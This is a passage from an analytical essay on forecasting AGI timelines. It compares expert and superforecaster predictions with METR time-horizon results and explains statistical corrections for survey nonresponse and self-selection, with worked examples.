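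On the AGI question, forecasters also have to predict their fellow panellists' judgments, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it has. LEAP's first report had a similar problem. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of three descriptions of AI progress, but the report presented those shares as the probabilities of the three outcomes. The two can differ, since someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect a third of the panel to call it moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after forum users objected.

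### Forecasts of METR's time horizons

LEAP's panel also forecast the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the best models at about 50 minutes and found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

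LEAP used the stricter 80% time horizon. In spring 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the panel gave these median forecasts:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The field had already made most of the progress that experts expected that year, with more than seven months left.

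By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The panel forecast 80% horizons, which are much shorter than 50% horizons, so we can't compare its forecasts directly with the 27 hours. But the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would be right only if the best model's 80% horizon were about an eighth of its 50% horizon.

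A rough extrapolation suggests it is longer than that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would have gone from 3.1 hours in May to 8 hours in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites estimates based on models' general test scores that work out at roughly six hours for Google's models and nine for OpenAI's. So AI may already be at or very close to the level the median expert expected in 2030.

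LEAP's experts were too pessimistic about these tests, while the AI Digest forecasters, who had much shorter timelines, were about right on theirs. This comparison doesn't show whether short timelines come from better knowledge, because the two groups answered different questions at different times. Within the AI Digest group, people with shorter timelines did no better than the others. Perhaps people who follow AI closely enough to answer such a survey predict test scores well whatever they think about AGI.

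### Why a good short-term record may not carry over to AGI

Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think we can infer about progress toward AGI from progress on tests. If both predict a score of 40% and the result is 40.7%, both forecasts were accurate, but we haven't learned which of them is right about AGI.

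Tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult. METR says its original tasks had clear instructions and success criteria that a computer could check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define. The people it timed were also new to each task and would take longer than someone who already knew the project. An 8-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

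AI models perform much worse on real work than their test scores suggest. Naam calculates that they reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's own work and about 16 minutes in OpenAI's, while test scores suggest hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They complete 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code for running finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

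METR has started to test judgement as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers. Automatic checking is harder for a task like choosing a research direction. If AGI depends on tasks of this kind, someone who correctly predicted the coding scores could still predict AGI decades too early.

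These results don't all favour long timelines. OpenAI's 46% was up from 23% in March, and its agents' success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same seven months. The AI Digest forecasters, who were unusually optimistic about AI, predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. AI can affect the real world sooner than people expect, even while it still fails at a lot of ordinary work.

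The other problem is that a superforecaster's record usually covers questions that resolve within a year, while a forecast for 2050 depends on how progress accumulates over decades. Suppose one forecaster expects progress to continue at its current rate and another expects it to slow sharply after 2030 because companies run out of money or electricity. Their forecasts for 2027 could be identical. Scores on next year's questions can still be used to identify people who don't follow the technology or who regularly exaggerate, but not to tell which of these two forecasters is right.

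### Outsiders who saw inside Anthropic

Another way to test for expertise is to show insiders' evidence to people who don't have the insiders' jobs. If the evidence is good, outsiders should move toward the insiders' view. Something like this happened in 2026, when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its AI, and interviewing the people who build it. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up its own development.) The team's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

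In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up that year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Rodriguez reports that some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off changed their minds. Zvi argues they should have expected this, because people who had already seen such information had been loudly warning about it.

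This suggests that at least some of the gap between Anthropic's staff and outsiders came from information. If the gap were purely an effect of working there, visitors who didn't work there wouldn't have been persuaded. But METR's team had also chosen to work on AI risk, and may have been easier to persuade than a group of economists. Naam cites an analysis by two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. Readers can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic removed it from the public report. The team was also measuring the speed of progress at one company, which is only part of what determines when AGI will arrive.

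### Following people through job changes

None of these results comes from following the same people into and out of their jobs, which would be the most direct way to separate the explanations. A study could recruit several hundred people who might join an AI company, such as doctoral students in machine learning, and ask them every few months when they expect AGI. It would need to start before they applied for jobs, because a change of mind before applying counts as selection rather than an effect of the job. It would also need several answers from each person before the move, because a single answer may not be typical.

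Everyone's forecasts also change as AI improves, so the researchers would have to compare people who moved with people who didn't over the same period. Suppose people who later join AI companies start with a typical forecast of 12 years, and people who stay elsewhere start with 20. Two years later, the movers' forecast is 7 years and the stayers' is 15. The stayers' forecast has fallen by a quarter, and the same proportional fall would have brought the movers' to 9. The two groups were already 8 years apart before anyone moved, and the movers' forecast fell by an extra 2 years after they changed jobs.

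That second fall could come from expertise or from a role effect. To tell which, the researchers could ask questions that resolve within a year, such as ones about test scores and time horizons, and see whether movers became more accurate than stayers. They could also compare what people say anonymously with what they say in public. If an employee says 7 years to a journalist and 12 in private, the job has changed what they say more than what they believe.

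Movers and stayers may differ in other ways, such as ambition. It would be better to compare people who narrowly got a job with people who narrowly missed it. Better still, a fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could be awarded by lottery. A fixed end date would also help in studying departures, because people who leave when their contract runs out haven't chosen to go.

The study would need about 32 movers and 280 stayers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the gap between the two sides in the debating experiment. An effect of that size would turn a 20-year forecast into about 16 years. This is based on the assumption that between one survey and the next, about a third of people raise their forecast by half or more, or cut it by a third or more, for no particular reason. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a panel of 339 experts who already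 make forecasts every month. If 5% of them joined an AI company each year, the panel would have enough movers in about two years. Detecting an effect half as large would require more movers than the panel could realistically supply.

The hardest part might be keeping people in the study. New employees are busy, and their contracts may limit what they can tell outsiders. A company might not mind one employee giving a researcher a predicted date, but it could object if the study showed all its employees' dates moving closer in the same month, since rivals might guess that it had a new model.

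## Correcting a survey's numbers

Until a study tracks people through job changes, readers have to work with surveys that asked each person once. An analyst can correct some of the errors in these surveys, but first has to decide whose opinion the corrected number should describe.

A corrected survey result could describe the views of everyone the organisers invited, or of the whole field, including people the invitation list left out, such as company researchers who don't publish. It could also estimate what a randomly chosen person would believe if they knew as much as the experts do. An official who wants to know how AI researchers will react to a new law needs the field's opinion. For deciding how soon to prepare for AGI, the opinion of well-informed people in general would be more useful, because people's timelines affect who enters the field. Even a perfectly corrected result is still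 an opinion about AGI and may be wrong.

### Reweighting

Suppose a survey team invites 1,000 people and asks whether they expect AGI within ten years. The "others" are economists and policy researchers.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Expect AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 100 | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Academics | 700 | 70 | 14 (20%) |
| Others | 200 | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 55 (39%) |

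The raw result is 39%. But laboratory staff supplied 29% of the answers and make up only 10% of the people invited. Reweighting gives each group its share of the invitation list:

0.10 × 80% + 0.70 × 20% + 0.20 × 30% = 28%

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same number by a different calculation. It weights each answer by 1 divided by the chance that such a person would answer. Four in ten laboratory staff and one in ten academics answered, so each laboratory respondent counts as 2.5 people and each academic respondent counts as 10. The method is most useful when people differ in many ways, such as age, country and number of citations. The analyst then estimates each person's chance of answering from all of these together.

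Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few people. If one academic changed their answer, the 28% would move by one percentage point, while one laboratory employee could move it by only a quarter of a point. The usual margin of error, which accounts for chance but not bias, is about 7 points either way.

The 28% describes the people on the list. To describe the field, the team would need to know who belongs to it, and nobody has a complete register. Suppose the list missed most company researchers because they publish so little, and the field is really 30% laboratory staff, 50% academics and 20% others. The corrected figure is then 40%, which is close to the raw figure only by coincidence. An analyst can therefore move the result by 12 points just by changing the target population.

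### A reweighted survey of economists

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used reweighting in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey about AI progress and the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) completed the survey: 90 economists, 30 people from the AI industry and 27 AI policy researchers. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they kept 69, 27 and 25 respectively. They also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who came from a list of only 54 that the team reached through its existing connections.

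The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. That is a lot of time to ask of someone who considers AI forecasting a waste of it, and may also explain why the economists who took part were relatively junior. Of the economists on the invitation list, 57% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 26% of those who took part. The share working in North America was also lower among participants, at 35% compared with 55% of those invited.

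The team reweighted the economists by experience and continent using raking. This method adjusts the weights to match the list on experience, then on continent, and repeats the two steps until the sample matches on both at once. The economist with the largest final weight counted about 13 times as much as the one with the smallest.

The correction had little effect on most of the results. The economists' median forecast for economic growth stayed at 2.5% a year for both 2030 and 2050. The changes were larger in a scenario where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Forecast growth around 2050 fell from 4.0% to 3.5%, and the forecast share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 fell from 58% to 55%. So the correction made rapid AI progress look less important for growth but more important for jobs. Knowing that the sample was too junior and too European would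 not have been enough to predict this.

Karger and colleagues had too few AI industry staff to reweight their answers. They sent roughly 2,200 invitations to people in the industry, counting duplicates, and 30 people finished. They advise readers to treat this group's results as describing the people recruited, not the wider industry. Any claim from the survey about what "AI industry professionals" expect would therefore rest on 27 people willing to spend a working day on a questionnaire.

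Reweighting can change a result much more when the sample is more lopsided. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) examines studies that estimate AI's effect on jobs from records of conversations with AI systems. Computing and mathematical workers account for 32% of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude but only 3.4% of US employment. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the records to match the workforce, the estimated effect on employment shrank by 93% for Anthropic's data and 42% for Microsoft's. Collecting more conversations from the same users would not have helped, just as inviting another thousand people from the same laboratories wouldn't make a timeline survey more representative.

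### When people with different opinions stay silent

The 28% is right only if, within each group, the people who answered hold the same opinions, on average, as those who didn't. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Official statistics usually rely on it too, as Manski (2016) points out in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*.

The assumption that non-respondents in each group hold the same views as respondents could easily be false for AI timelines. If academics who think AGI is a silly idea delete the invitation, those who don't respond will be more sceptical than those who do. If non-respondents in every group are 10 percentage points less likely than respondents to expect AGI within ten years, the figure for everyone invited is 19%.

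The error could also go the other way. Suppose many academics expect AGI soon but don't answer the survey for fear of ridicule, so that 40% of academic non-respondents expect it within ten years. If the other two groups' non-respondents resemble their respondents, the true figure is 41%. In that case, the raw 39% was nearly right, and reweighting made the estimate less accurate.

Survey respondents may differ from non-respondents in their attitude to AI even when the two groups look alike in other ways. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists to rate research ideas that AI had generated from their recent papers. The invitations covered 121,640 papers, and 6,749 scientists returned usable ratings. Respondents didn't differ from non-respondents on any observed characteristic, and inverse-probability weighting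 barely changed the results. These checks suggest that field and seniority didn't skew the ratings. But a scientist who dislikes AI may be less likely to spend 15 minutes rating its ideas, and no public record would show this.

Analysts can rarely find out how well reweighting worked, because they don't know what the non-respondents would have said. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) could check in *Selection in Surveys*, because government records showed the jobs and earnings of everyone invited to the survey they studied, including people who didn't respond. Statistics Norway had invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about work during the 2020 lockdown, and 47% of those invited online took part.

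The records showed that 57% of the population had been employed before the lockdown, compared with 65% of the participants. Reweighting by the characteristics of people's home towns hardly reduced such errors, and reweighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status often increased them. Among people offered the largest rewards, the survey overstated the share who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points before this second reweighting and 4.6 points after it.

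The larger rewards raised the response rate from 46% to 52%, but they also made some errors bigger. Before the lockdown, participants without a reward had earned 18% more than the population, and those with the largest rewards had earned 30% more. These errors concern employment rather than opinions about AI, so their size doesn't carry over to timelines. Still, paying people, or matching them on age and sex, won't necessarily bring a survey's result closer to the truth.

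The problem can also vary from question to question within a survey. Lafférs et al. (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, studied the 2024 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. They estimated that the correlation between people's reluctance to take part and their answers was close to zero for some questions and about 0.5 for others. Nonresponse could likewise badly distort an AI survey's results on dates while leaving its results on extinction risk accurate.

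### Bounds that assume nothing

An analyst can still work out limits without assuming anything about the 860 people who didn't answer. Of the 1,000 people invited, 55 said they expect AGI within ten years. If all 860 non-respondents agree with them, the total is 915, so the true share is between 5.5% and 91.5%.

These limits are known as Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. If a is the share of people who answer and b is the share of those who say yes, the bounds run from

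ab to ab + (1 − a)

The distance between the bounds is 1 − a, the share of people who didn't answer. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't reduce it unless a larger share replied. Reweighting doesn't reduce it either, because it adds no information about what nonrespondents think.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, applied this to a US election poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Excluding undecided voters, the conventional estimate of Donald Trump's support was 54.4%, give or take 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, the estimate became 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points.

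Surveys of AI researchers aren't much better. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, the 582 researchers in the sample were 6.2% of those who received the invitation. The bounds on any yes-or-no question would be about 94 percentage points apart. If fewer than half of the people invited answer, the median forecast for everyone invited could be any date, because the rest could all expect AGI next year or all expect it never. That applies to the 2047 date for HLMI in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

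Such wide bounds have never been popular. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used the idea for surveys in 1953 but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. In the Norwegian survey, the bounds on employment before the lockdown were 30% and 83%. They contained the true figure of 57% but were too wide to be much use for government planning.

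Assuming a limit on how much non-respondents differ from respondents gives a more useful range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a "vast middle ground" between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single number. If non-respondents in each group of the invented survey are within 10 percentage points of the respondents, the share expecting AGI within ten years is between 19% and 37%.

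| Assumption about the people who didn't answer | Share of everyone invited who expect AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| Same as respondents in their group | 28% |
| 10 points lower in every group | 19% |
| 10 points higher in every group | 37% |
| 40% of silent academics expect it, other groups as respondents | 41% |
| None | 5.5% to 91.5% |

The 10 points are a judgement, and readers can substitute their own. In the election poll, Dominitz and Manski tried assuming that non-respondents were up to 10 points less likely than respondents to support Trump. This fairly modest assumption turned a clear lead into a tie, with a result of 49.5%, give or take 5.1 points.

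### Heckman's selection model

James Heckman's selection model tries to estimate how respondents differ from non-respondents instead of assuming it. It uses the same mathematics as the model of entry. For people with the same known characteristics, the average log forecast among those who answer is

μ + ρσλ

where μ is the average for everyone like them, σ is the spread of their forecasts, and ρ is the correlation between being inclined to answer and expecting AGI late. If people with short timelines are keener to answer, ρ is negative. The value of λ is higher for people who were less likely to answer.

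*Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) describes the two steps of the correction. The analyst first estimates everyone's chance of answering and calculates λ from it, then checks whether forecasts change with λ among the people who answered. Suppose respondents who had been unlikely to answer give earlier dates than similar respondents who had been likely to. That suggests the unlikely ones tended to answer only if they had short timelines, which makes ρ negative. Non-respondents would then probably give later dates, and the analyst can use the model to estimate how much later.

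The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the unexplained differences in people's forecasts and in their willingness to answer follow a joint bell curve. AI timeline forecasts may not fit this assumption, since some people answer "never". The second is that the analyst has an instrument, which is something that affects people's chance of answering but has no other connection with their forecasts.

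A random payment is a good instrument. Suppose the team in the invented survey offers money to half of the 700 academics, chosen at random. Of the 350 without the offer, 21 answer, and 6 of them expect AGI within ten years. Of the 350 with the offer, 49 answer, and 8 expect it. The two halves should hold much the same opinions, because chance decided who got the offer. So the money brought in about 28 extra respondents, of whom about 2, or 7%, expect AGI within ten years. If the 630 academics who didn't answer resemble these extra respondents, the overall figure falls from 28% to 20%. With so few answers, though, the difference between the halves could easily be due to chance.

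Some surveys of academics have used random payments in this way. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey of US professors in which researchers randomly varied rewards and reminders. About 1.9% of the professors who got neither completed the survey, compared with 4.5% of those who got the most of both. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), which uses the same survey, reports that the team emailed 131,672 people and 4,388 completed it.

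AI Impacts could try something similar with data it may already have from its 2023 test of payments, by comparing the dates that the paid and unpaid groups gave before it extended the offer to everyone. With roughly 1,000 people invited in each group, only a large difference would be detectable, but the comparison would take very little work.

Heckman's model can be badly wrong even with random payments. Dutz and colleagues used the Norwegian rewards as an instrument, and the model estimated employment before the lockdown at 83%. The true figure was 57%, so the uncorrected estimate of 65% was much closer.

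Dutz and colleagues think the model failed because there were two kinds of non-respondents. Some people saw the invitation but were too busy to answer without a reward, and they were especially likely to have jobs. Others probably never saw it and seem to have been less likely to have jobs. The model extrapolated from the busy people as if the rest were even more like them. When Dutz and colleagues built a model that used reminders as well as rewards to separate the two kinds, its estimates were closer to the truth.

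An AI survey could have the same problem. A payment may attract academics who find the subject silly, while a reminder reaches laboratory staff who missed the first email. An analyst who studied only the payment would conclude that non-respondents expect AGI late, and one who studied only the reminder might conclude the opposite. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) says that comparing early and late respondents may still be better than no correction if the organisers didn't vary payments at random, but it advises caution about extrapolating from reminders alone.

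Many researchers use Heckman's model without an instrument, so the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, reviewed 165 papers in leading journals on business strategy and organisations, and found that researchers claimed to have a valid instrument in only 54.

An instrument for entering AI work is even harder to find. High salaries attract people to the field, but they rise when investors expect rapid progress, and the investors' enthusiasm may itself persuade people that AGI is close. Living near an AI company makes a job there more likely, but it also means hearing more about AI from friends and neighbours. A lottery for work visas or fellowships would be better, because chance decides who gets in. But it covers only people who applied. It can't show what someone who thought AGI was a century away, and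 never considered applying, would believe after seeing the same evidence.

### Reversing the model of entry

Without an instrument, we can still ask how large the correction would be under different assumptions. The model of entry started with what informed people typically expect and calculated what those who join a field would say. Running it backwards gives

typical informed forecast = group's forecast × e^(rσλ)

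where r is the correlation between expecting AGI early and being inclined to enter. Suppose a laboratory's staff typically expect AGI in 5 years. Under the assumptions of the main example (10% of informed people enter, r = 0.5 and σ = 0.8), the multiplier is about 2, so informed people in general would typically expect AGI in about 10 years.

| Share who enter | Correlation (r) | Corrected forecast |
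|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 5 years |
| 10% | 0.2 | 7 years |
| 50% | 0.5 | 7 years |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 years |
| 1% | 0.5 | 15 years |

This is best reported as a range of 5 to 15 years, with the assumptions behind each end. Nobody has measured r, so there is no good reason to single out 10 years. The spread σ is uncertain too. If it were 1.2 instead of 0.8, the fourth row would give about 14 years.

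Some of the gap between laboratory staff and outsiders may come from what the staff know, so the gap alone isn't enough to estimate r. In the invented survey, 80% of laboratory staff and 20% of academics expect AGI within ten years. If laboratory staff were the 10% most inclined to enter and academics represented everyone else, sorting alone would produce this gap with an r of about 0.7. A smaller r would also produce it if the staff had some real evidence that the academics haven't seen. In that case, an analyst who used 0.7 would remove the effect of that evidence along with the bias.

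With r at 0.5, the model implies that if 80% of laboratory staff expect AGI within ten years, about 45% of informed people in general would. This is compatible with the 28% from reweighting, which estimates what the people on the list, mostly academics, believe now. The model instead estimates what a random person would believe after learning what laboratory staff know, if it is right about how those staff came to be there.

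The same correction applies to people who chose their role because they expect AGI late. If a group of well-known sceptics typically says 40 years, and expecting AGI late had just as strong an effect on who joined the group, dividing by 2 gives a corrected forecast of about 20 years.

### Rewarding honest answers

Survey teams can also reward people for honest answers, which helps if respondents are misstating their beliefs. One method is a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state the probability they really believe. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes the chance is 30%, the expected penalties are:

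- saying 30%: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- saying 50%: 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.5² = 0.25
- saying 10%: 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25

Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected penalty larger. But nobody can calculate the score until the event happens or the deadline passes. For a question about AGI within ten years, the team might have to wait until 2036 to pay people. As with bets, some respondents expect to have no use for the money by then. Scoring rules work much better for questions about next year.

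The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for questions that nobody can check. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. They earn points for predicting well and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The points for an answer are roughly

ln(actual share who gave it / predicted share)

The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who expects AGI soon will usually give a higher estimate of how common that view is than a sceptic will. They should therefore expect their true opinion to be more common than respondents predict on average, so giving it is likely to earn them the most points. In theory, honesty is the best strategy if there are enough other respondents and they answer honestly.

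Neither method corrects for who answers. If all 140 respondents to the invented survey were already honest, the result would still be 39%, because the 860 others would still be missing. The debating experiment also suggested that rewards wouldn't undo a role's effect on sincere beliefs.

Self-selection can also distort truth-serum scores. Suppose respondents correctly predict that 28% of everyone on the list expect AGI within ten years, but 39% of the actual answers are "yes" because laboratory staff were keener to answer. Saying yes then earns ln(0.39 / 0.28), or 0.33 points, while saying no loses 0.17. An analyst might conclude that the people who said yes knew something the others had missed, when they scored higher only because of who replied. In the 2025 survey on digital minds, experts underestimated their own group's answers, so truth-serum scoring would have favoured the higher estimates,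 even if the gap came only from who took part.

### Correcting twice, or correcting one side

A reader who knows about these biases can easily correct for the same one twice. Suppose AGI researchers say 5 years and other AI researchers say 10. A reader decides that the whole gap is bias and doubles the AGI researchers' forecast to 10 years. The reader then adds 20% for the role effect, because AI companies pay these researchers, and gets 12 years. But if their pay had shortened their forecasts, the doubling already corrected for that. The doubling also removed any part of the gap that came from something useful the researchers had learned.

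Forecasters may have already corrected their own numbers. An employee who privately leans toward 4 years might say 6, knowing that many colleagues also joined because they expected short timelines. A reader who then doubles the 6 years to allow for self-selection has corrected for it twice. Published forecasts are easier to use when forecasters explain their adjustments.

A team can apply two corrections to a survey if they address different errors. It can reweight the responses because laboratory staff are overrepresented, and separately adjust the staff's forecasts because of who chooses to work at a laboratory. But it shouldn't apply the second adjustment, such as doubling the time to the forecast date, to the whole survey, since that would treat the economists as if they had joined a laboratory too.

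Correcting only the forecasts one disagrees with can distort a survey's result more than correcting none. Suppose laboratory staff forecast 5 years, sceptics forecast 40, and sorting has shifted both groups' forecasts by a factor of 2. The geometric mean of the two forecasts is about 14 years.

| Which group the reader corrects | Laboratory staff | Sceptics | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 years | 40 years | 14 years |
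| Both | 10 years | 20 years | 14 years |
| Laboratory staff only | 10 years | 40 years | 20 years |
| Sceptics only | 5 years | 20 years | 10 years |

Correcting both groups' forecasts brings them much closer together without changing the middle estimate. Someone who already doubts that AGI is near will naturally correct only the laboratory staff's forecasts and get 20 years, while someone who already expects it soon will correct only the sceptics' and get 10. Both methods are reasonable, but each moves the estimate toward what the person already believed.

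The two groups may need different corrections. Perhaps the sceptics mostly took unrelated jobs and only later formed an opinion about AGI, in which case r is close to zero for them and their estimate of 40 years should stand. That explanation needs evidence as much as the claim that laboratories attract believers does. A reader can guard against bias by choosing r for each group, and writing down the reason, before calculating how it changes the date.

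## A full example: reading forecasts from people with different stakes

An analyst can reweight a survey but not a single person's forecast, so the reader has to look at what the person predicted, what they stand to gain, how their predicted dates have changed and where their evidence came from. Several public forecasts from late 2026 are good practice because the forecasters have very different jobs and some of them changed their minds within days of each other.

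The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews the heads of AI companies, expects superintelligence by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, puts full automation at 2040. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, have expected AGI since before most people knew the term.

### What each person is predicting

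Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give the AI Futures Project's forecasts for two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of the authors think this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The authors' probabilities for this before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

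Patel (2026) also makes two predictions in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He thinks AI as good as the best humans at AI research is a couple of years away, possibly a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He doesn't attach probabilities to these dates, so a reader can't tell whether 2030 is his median or a date by which he is nearly certain it will happen.

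Erdil's median forecast of 2040 is for full automation, which may include physical work. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, he also answered a question much closer to the others' second milestone. They discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that it soon surpasses every human expert. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

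| Event | AI Futures Project | Patel | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches or replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 | Within a couple of years | No date given |
| AI surpasses or matches top experts in every field | 35–65% before 2028 | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | 10–20% within three years |
| Full automation | No date given | No date given | Median of 2040 |

The dates 2027 and 2040 are for different events, so the 13 years between them don't measure the disagreement. The second row gives a fairer comparison. The gap there is still large, since the odds at 50% are four to nine times the odds at 10–20%. But Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than he had expected, including that the world needs a plan at either probability.

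Hassabis is harder to place. Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division* quotes him as writing in August 2026 that he felt AGI was "close at hand". He gave no date in that statement, so nobody can mark it right or wrong. Legg was more specific, telling Patel in 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He used AGI to mean a machine that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. That is a much lower bar than beating top experts at everything, so his 2028 forecast is for a different milestone from the one the AI Futures Project expects in 2027.

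### Jobs, money and audiences

The next step is to list each forecaster's interests, from their own statements where possible, without assuming that the interests explain the forecast.

The AI Futures Project campaigns as well as forecasts. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes its proposal for the US and China to temporarily pause the most advanced AI research, and according to the group's website, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. An early date makes a pause seem more urgent. EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*, a wiki page, describes the group as a nonprofit that depends on donations and grants, though its tax filings would be better evidence than this second-hand description. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that one member of the scenario's team worked at a venture firm with an early investment in Anthropic.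 A pause could reduce the value of that investment, so the people around the forecast have interests that conflict with each other.

The sponsors of Patel's podcast in mid-2026 included Google's Gemini and the AI coding tool Cursor, according to the episode notes for his *Grant Sanderson* interview. Both companies presumably benefit when listeners are impressed by AI. But they were already sponsoring Patel around the time when, by his own account, he still thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Their money may have influenced him in other ways, but it doesn't explain why he changed his mind in the autumn.

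Erdil is the clearest example of why readers shouldn't guess a person's forecast from their job. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports that Google was discussing a deal to license some of the technology Mechanize is developing to automate work and hire some of its staff. By November, Patel was introducing Erdil as a researcher at Google DeepMind. Someone who knew only his career would probably expect him to have the shortest timeline of the three, but he has the longest.

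His business interests could explain either a late date or an early one, so we can't use them to work out why he gave a late one. eWeek's *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI* explains that Mechanize makes virtual environments, tests and training data for AI agents. A business like that could do well if AI needed many more years of training. But if he had said 2028, people would have said he needed to attract investors.

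Hassabis made his remark while announcing that he would stop running DeepMind day to day and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Alphabet, Google's parent company, sells AI and competes for researchers, so his audience included investors and possible recruits. Alphabet also employs Erdil, who expects full automation in 2040.

Legg's financial interests changed after he made his forecast. In 2011 he was already predicting human-level AI around 2028, and Google didn't buy DeepMind until 2014, so Google's money can't have been the original reason for his date. Selection is a better explanation for any bias in the forecast.

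### How their dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Kokotajlo acknowledged that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and gave a date of around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*.

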